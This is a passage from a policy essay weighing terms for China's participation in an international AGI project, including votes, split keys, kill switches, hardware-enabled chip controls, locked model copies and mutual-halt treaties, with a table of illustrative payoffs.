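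Founder status would raise China's rank and give it access to the switches and a part of the encrypted weights, but it would add little voting power. With ten founders instead of nine, a major decision would need seven votes, which the United States and six allies could still provide without China. China would also have to keep its right to buy equity from the 23% on sale, because an equal share of the other founders' 15% would leave it with less than 2%. For Washington, the main drawback of granting the title is political, though other large countries might then demand it too.

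Voting shares that rise with contribution would give China a way to raise its standing. Intelsat tied votes to use of its satellites, and an AI project could count money, chips or years of compliance. Suppose China started with 15% of the votes and gained two points a year. If major decisions needed 80% of the votes, China would have a veto after three years. If they needed two-thirds, a veto would take ten years, and the project might have built AGI long before then. Forethought prefers fixed votes because a state could otherwise gain power after AGI by rapidly increasing its population, including digital citizens. A formula based on past contributions would avoid that problem, but the United States would still have to give up its majority at some point or take China's extra votes from U.S. allies.

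A fixed date for renegotiation would address the fear of being stuck in a junior role. The charter's deadline could fall as late as five years after AGI, which is too late to help China much. Forethought has also proposed an international convention that would start when AI crossed set capability thresholds. The United States would pause frontier development for a month while countries drafted treaties.

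A capability trigger suits AI better than a date, but a month is very little time to negotiate. Intelsat's members needed more than two years just to agree on the text of their permanent terms, according to Forethought. The host would also see the test results first, so it could delay announcing that a model had crossed the threshold. China would need its own testers in the project and a rule that the limits on China lapse if talks fail. That rule would give Washington a reason to negotiate, but it could restart the race when AI was most dangerous.

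### Keys, switches and the location of the machines

Forethought would split the key to the encrypted weights so that two thirds of the founders had to cooperate to use it. One method it suggests is Shamir's secret sharing. To let any *k* founders recover a secret key *s*, the project chooses random numbers *a*₁ to *a*ₖ₋₁ and forms

*f*(*x*) = *s* + *a*₁*x* + … + *a*ₖ₋₁*x*ᵏ⁻¹

Each founder receives the value of *f* at a different point. Any *k* of these values determine the curve and therefore *s*, while fewer than *k* give no information about *s*. With nine founders, *k* is six. If China became the tenth, *k* would rise to seven, and the other nine could still unlock the weights without it.

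The project could instead split the key in two and give one half to China, so that nobody could unlock the weights without Chinese consent. This would protect China against a takeover, but China could also lock everyone else out. The split key would protect only stored weights, because the project has to decrypt a model to run it, and whoever controls the computers might copy it then.

Kill switches work while a model is running. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, describes a version in which *M* countries regularly send signed messages to the data centres, which keep operating only if at least *N* messages arrive. Stopping the machines therefore requires *M* − *N* + 1 countries to withhold their messages, or seven if there are ten countries and *N* is four. With ten countries, China could stop the machines alone only if *N* were ten, which would give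 every other country the same power. The designers could also give China several signing keys.

A switch is best at deterring a sudden seizure, because a host with enough time could disconnect it or move the models to other computers. A hacker might also trigger it, by mistake or on purpose. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* concedes that the United States might reject shared switches. It suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy them. If China owned a tenth of the chips, destroying them would reduce the project's computing power by a tenth, which would be expensive for China and would not come close to ending the project.

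Chips on Chinese soil would be a better guarantee because China could keep using them if the project broke down. If the project had 10 million H100-equivalents, putting a tenth of them in China would increase the country's current computing power by more than a third. But Washington would then be giving its main rival the chips it has tried to withhold. Putting the chips in a neutral country would reduce that risk, but a small host might give in to American pressure, and China could not easily reach the chips in a crisis.

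Modified AI chips might make the arrangement safer for both sides. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a mechanism to chips that can verify what they are doing, or enforce agreed rules, without revealing private data. The chips could also stop working unless other states regularly signed new operating licences. If both countries used such chips, each could disable much of the other's computing power. China would rarely need to do so, since the threat might be enough to make the leader slow down or share its technology.

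A licence that lets Washington disable the chips in China removes most of their value as insurance. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* offers a partial remedy in which the chips can always run approved work, such as answering questions with a model that has passed safety tests. China would then keep its existing AI services after a dispute, though it could not train new models on those chips.

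This hardware has serious weaknesses. If one state secretly found a way around the rules, it could advance faster while the other's chips still enforced them, and it could refuse to sign the update that fixed the flaw. Beijing already suspects that American chips contain hidden controls. It would have to inspect both the design and the factories, and it might still not be satisfied.

### Know-how and a way out

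Management posts would give China early warning of what the project was doing. A Chinese deputy director could attend meetings, question staff and report home, much as Wang Ganchang could at Dubna. The United States would fear espionage. These posts would also be worth little if the work happened elsewhere. Under Forethought's proposal, the project would hire companies such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind to develop the AI, so a Chinese official at headquarters might know less than a junior engineer at the contractor.

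Full technical access would address the fear of permanent dependence. Members would receive the code, training methods and research results under an irrevocable licence. This would probably be the most attractive offer for China, because it joined Dubna and ITER on similar terms. But full access would also help a rival develop frontier AI without the project. A contractor could undermine the guarantee by handing over documents without passing on its engineers' practical knowledge.

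The United States would give up much less by sharing safety methods. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) thinks it would want even its adversaries to adopt, for example, a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. Sharing such methods could reduce the risk of an AI accident in China, but it would not make China less dependent on American models.

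A right to leave with a copy of the work would make joining easier to reverse. With the weights, code and data, China could restart its own programme from the project's level, provided it still had enough chips and trained staff. The danger for the United States is that China would join, wait for a breakthrough and leave. A notice period would discourage this if China could take only work finished before it gave notice.

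The United States would give up less by providing a locked copy. The copy would run in China on special chips that prevented anyone from extracting the weights or removing the safeguards. China could use the model privately, and the project could not take it back. If the project delivered each model six months after first using it, and the United States then broke the agreement, China would be about six months behind, which is close to its present lag. That would be much better for China than relying on an API that Washington could cut off within hours.

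A locked copy of the model would still leave China in a weaker position than it has today, because China could run the model but not build on it. A six-month gap could also become decisive if AI research were accelerating. The locked copy would therefore work best alongside a right to keep smaller laboratories at home, so that China would still have people who know how to train models if the arrangement collapsed.

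### Whether leaving out Taiwan would help

Beijing claims Taiwan as part of China and would probably refuse to sign a treaty that treated Taiwan as a founding state, so Forethought leaves Taiwan off the list of founders. Taiwan could still invest as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses in some other international bodies, and Forethought suggests it might get discounted equity in return for providing chip factories.

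This removes an obstacle but gives China no positive reason to join. It also creates an awkward ranking, because China and Taiwan would both be later members, below New Zealand. Making China a founder would solve that problem, but Taiwan, which makes the chips, would then have good reason to ask why it lacks a kill switch when China, which threatens it, has one.

The sovereignty promises would be harder to settle than Taiwan's name. The charter forbids using AI to violate any country's sovereignty, and Beijing could say that American AI defending Taiwan violated China's. The United States could say that a Chinese attack broke the same rule. If Taiwan were a member, a Chinese blockade might also count as aggression against a member and cost China its benefits. Beijing would see that the project could punish it over Taiwan, whatever name Taiwan used.

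### Arrangements that avoid a ranking

Formal parity would give Washington and Beijing equal votes and require both to agree on major decisions. This would remove the insult of a minority share, but it would not solve the problem Mao saw in the joint fleet, that owning half would not mean controlling half. Even with equal votes, China would be exposed to a seizure if Americans ran the laboratory on American soil.

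A mutual halt avoids this because nobody builds the system that the host might seize. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that both countries cap training and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence. Any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a monitored facility. Both countries could keep using existing models. The paper acknowledges that the United States would give up its technological lead and that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

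Both countries would give up a lot under the cap. China would have to end its open releases near the frontier, but it would not have to depend on an American project afterwards. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* argues that a treaty could replace the current American hardware controls with rules "on equal terms", which would remove one of Beijing's main grievances.

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) counts Beijing's support for a UN institution to govern AI as encouraging, but that support is not a promise to halt. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause on 8 September, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to the Center for American Progress, an American think tank. Beijing could test that excuse by offering to pause under inspection.

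Scholefield and colleagues recommend a milder option, a treaty under which each country would keep its laboratories and a network of safety institutes would audit large training runs and could pause dangerous ones. Sheehan thinks binding agreements with real force are probably impossible for now, so he proposes only that each side improve safety for its own reasons and exchange information about risks. China would not have to accept a lower rank under either approach, but there would be no single project far enough ahead of its rivals to slow down without one close behind.

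Bostrom proposes letting foreigners, including governments that Washington considers rivals, buy shares in American AI companies, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. China would be an investor rather than a junior partner, and it could keep its own programme. Shares might carry different voting rights. In his example, one class has one vote per share and another has 1,000. If 1% of all shares were in the 1,000-vote class and China held 20% of all shares, all in the one-vote class, it would receive 20% of the profits but have only 1.8% of the votes.

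Bostrom acknowledges that investment is not yet enough to make America's rivals abandon their own AI projects, though it might make them race less hard. He adds that China might be more willing to close its programme for an intergovernmental project than for an American company. The main risk to investors is expropriation. He suggests reducing it with treaties, foreign data centres and wide ownership among political and business elites, who would lose money if Washington seized the company. Wide ownership might restrain Washington, but Beijing may not want its own elites' fortunes to depend on an American company.

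### A sample package

Suppose the founders offered China the following terms:

- founder status, while keeping the right to buy equity from the 23%
- a veto over amendments, deployment (including internal use), weight releases, transfers of intellectual property and the training limit, but not over emergency shutdowns or enforcement
- talks on new terms as soon as AI crosses an agreed capability threshold
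- locked copies of the project's models, delivered after six months
- a right to keep training at home below the limit

The participation condition gives a rough idea of how much the guarantees would help. The table starts from the original example, in which staying out was worth 5. It then adds the package's guarantees one at a time, along with two that are not in the package. All the values are invented.

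| Terms | Gain | Loss | Status cost | Confidence needed | If staying out is worth −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter as drafted | 20 | 40 | 3 | 80% | 55% |
| Add founder status | 20 | 40 | 1 | 77% | 52% |
| Add the veto and earlier talks | 20 | 30 | 1 | 72% | 42% |
| Add locked copies and home training (**full package**) | 20 | 20 | 1 | 65% | 28% |
| Also put chips in China | 20 | 12 | 1 | 56% | 9% |
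| Also give full technical access | 26 | 12 | 1 | 47% | 8% |

The package helps, but if staying out is worth 5, China still has to be fairly confident in a government it distrusts. If China expects to fall behind and values staying out at −10, it could join with much less trust. If it expects to catch up and values staying out at 12, it would need 83% confidence even with the package. Better guarantees alone are therefore unlikely to persuade China if it expects to catch up.

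In this example, the package is also better for China than equal votes without the copies. Equality would remove the harm to China's status, and the veto would cut the possible loss from a betrayal to 30, but China would still need 70% confidence. The comparison depends heavily on the locked copies working. If they were useless after a betrayal, the possible loss would go back to 30 and the package would require 72% confidence.

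Generous treatment of outsiders could undo some of this. If China valued good standing at 10, the package would have to be worth more than 10 rather than more than 5, and the confidence needed would rise to about 78%. The founders could respond by reserving the locked copies for members while keeping the sovereignty promises for everyone.

### Whether Washington could accept such terms

The most serious objection to the package is that any terms good enough for Beijing would be unacceptable to Washington. Belfield rules out including adversaries because of the "unacceptably high risk" of espionage and theft. Forethought is reluctant to give authoritarian countries much formal power because the project might grow into something like a world government. Sheehan rejects any bargain in which China promises more safety in return for looser chip controls, because he thinks a half-hearted concession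 would not produce real safety work.

These objections are stronger against some guarantees than others. Founder status, earlier talks and a veto over amendments would not give China any technology. Locked copies would give it useful models but, if the hardware worked, no means to improve them. Chips in China and full technical access would be much harder to justify to Congress, so the sample package leaves them out.

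Washington's willingness also depends on how dangerous it thinks a race would be. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* models two rivals choosing between an agreement and a race. Let an agreement be worth 1 to a state and victory in the race *v*, with defeat and catastrophe both worth zero. If the state has a chance *w* of winning provided that no catastrophe occurs, it should prefer the agreement when the risk of catastrophe exceeds

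1 − 1/(*wv*)

If victory is worth 1.5 and the state has a 75% chance of winning, it should accept an agreement only if the risk is above 11%, which is close to the paper's own estimate of about 10%. For a clear leader with a 90% chance of winning, the threshold rises to 26%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* reports that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, which would be too low to persuade such a leader.

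A junior role for China could help here. If leading the project with 52% of the votes were worth 1.2 to Washington instead of 1, the necessary risk would fall from 26% to 11%. An American majority may therefore make a deal possible for the United States, even though it makes the deal less attractive to China. But if Chinese espionage reduced that value back to 1, the necessary risk would return to 26%.

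In Forethought's newsletter, MacAskill writes that he has become more hesitant about an international project because he now gives more weight to the possibility that the intelligence explosion will be slower and that ordinary commercial incentives will make AI safe. A US government that agreed with him would see less reason to offer China concessions in return for restraint, which would make agreement harder. A government that expected a fast and dangerous race might offer a great deal, particularly since, by the halt proposal's estimate, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months if the US paused alone.
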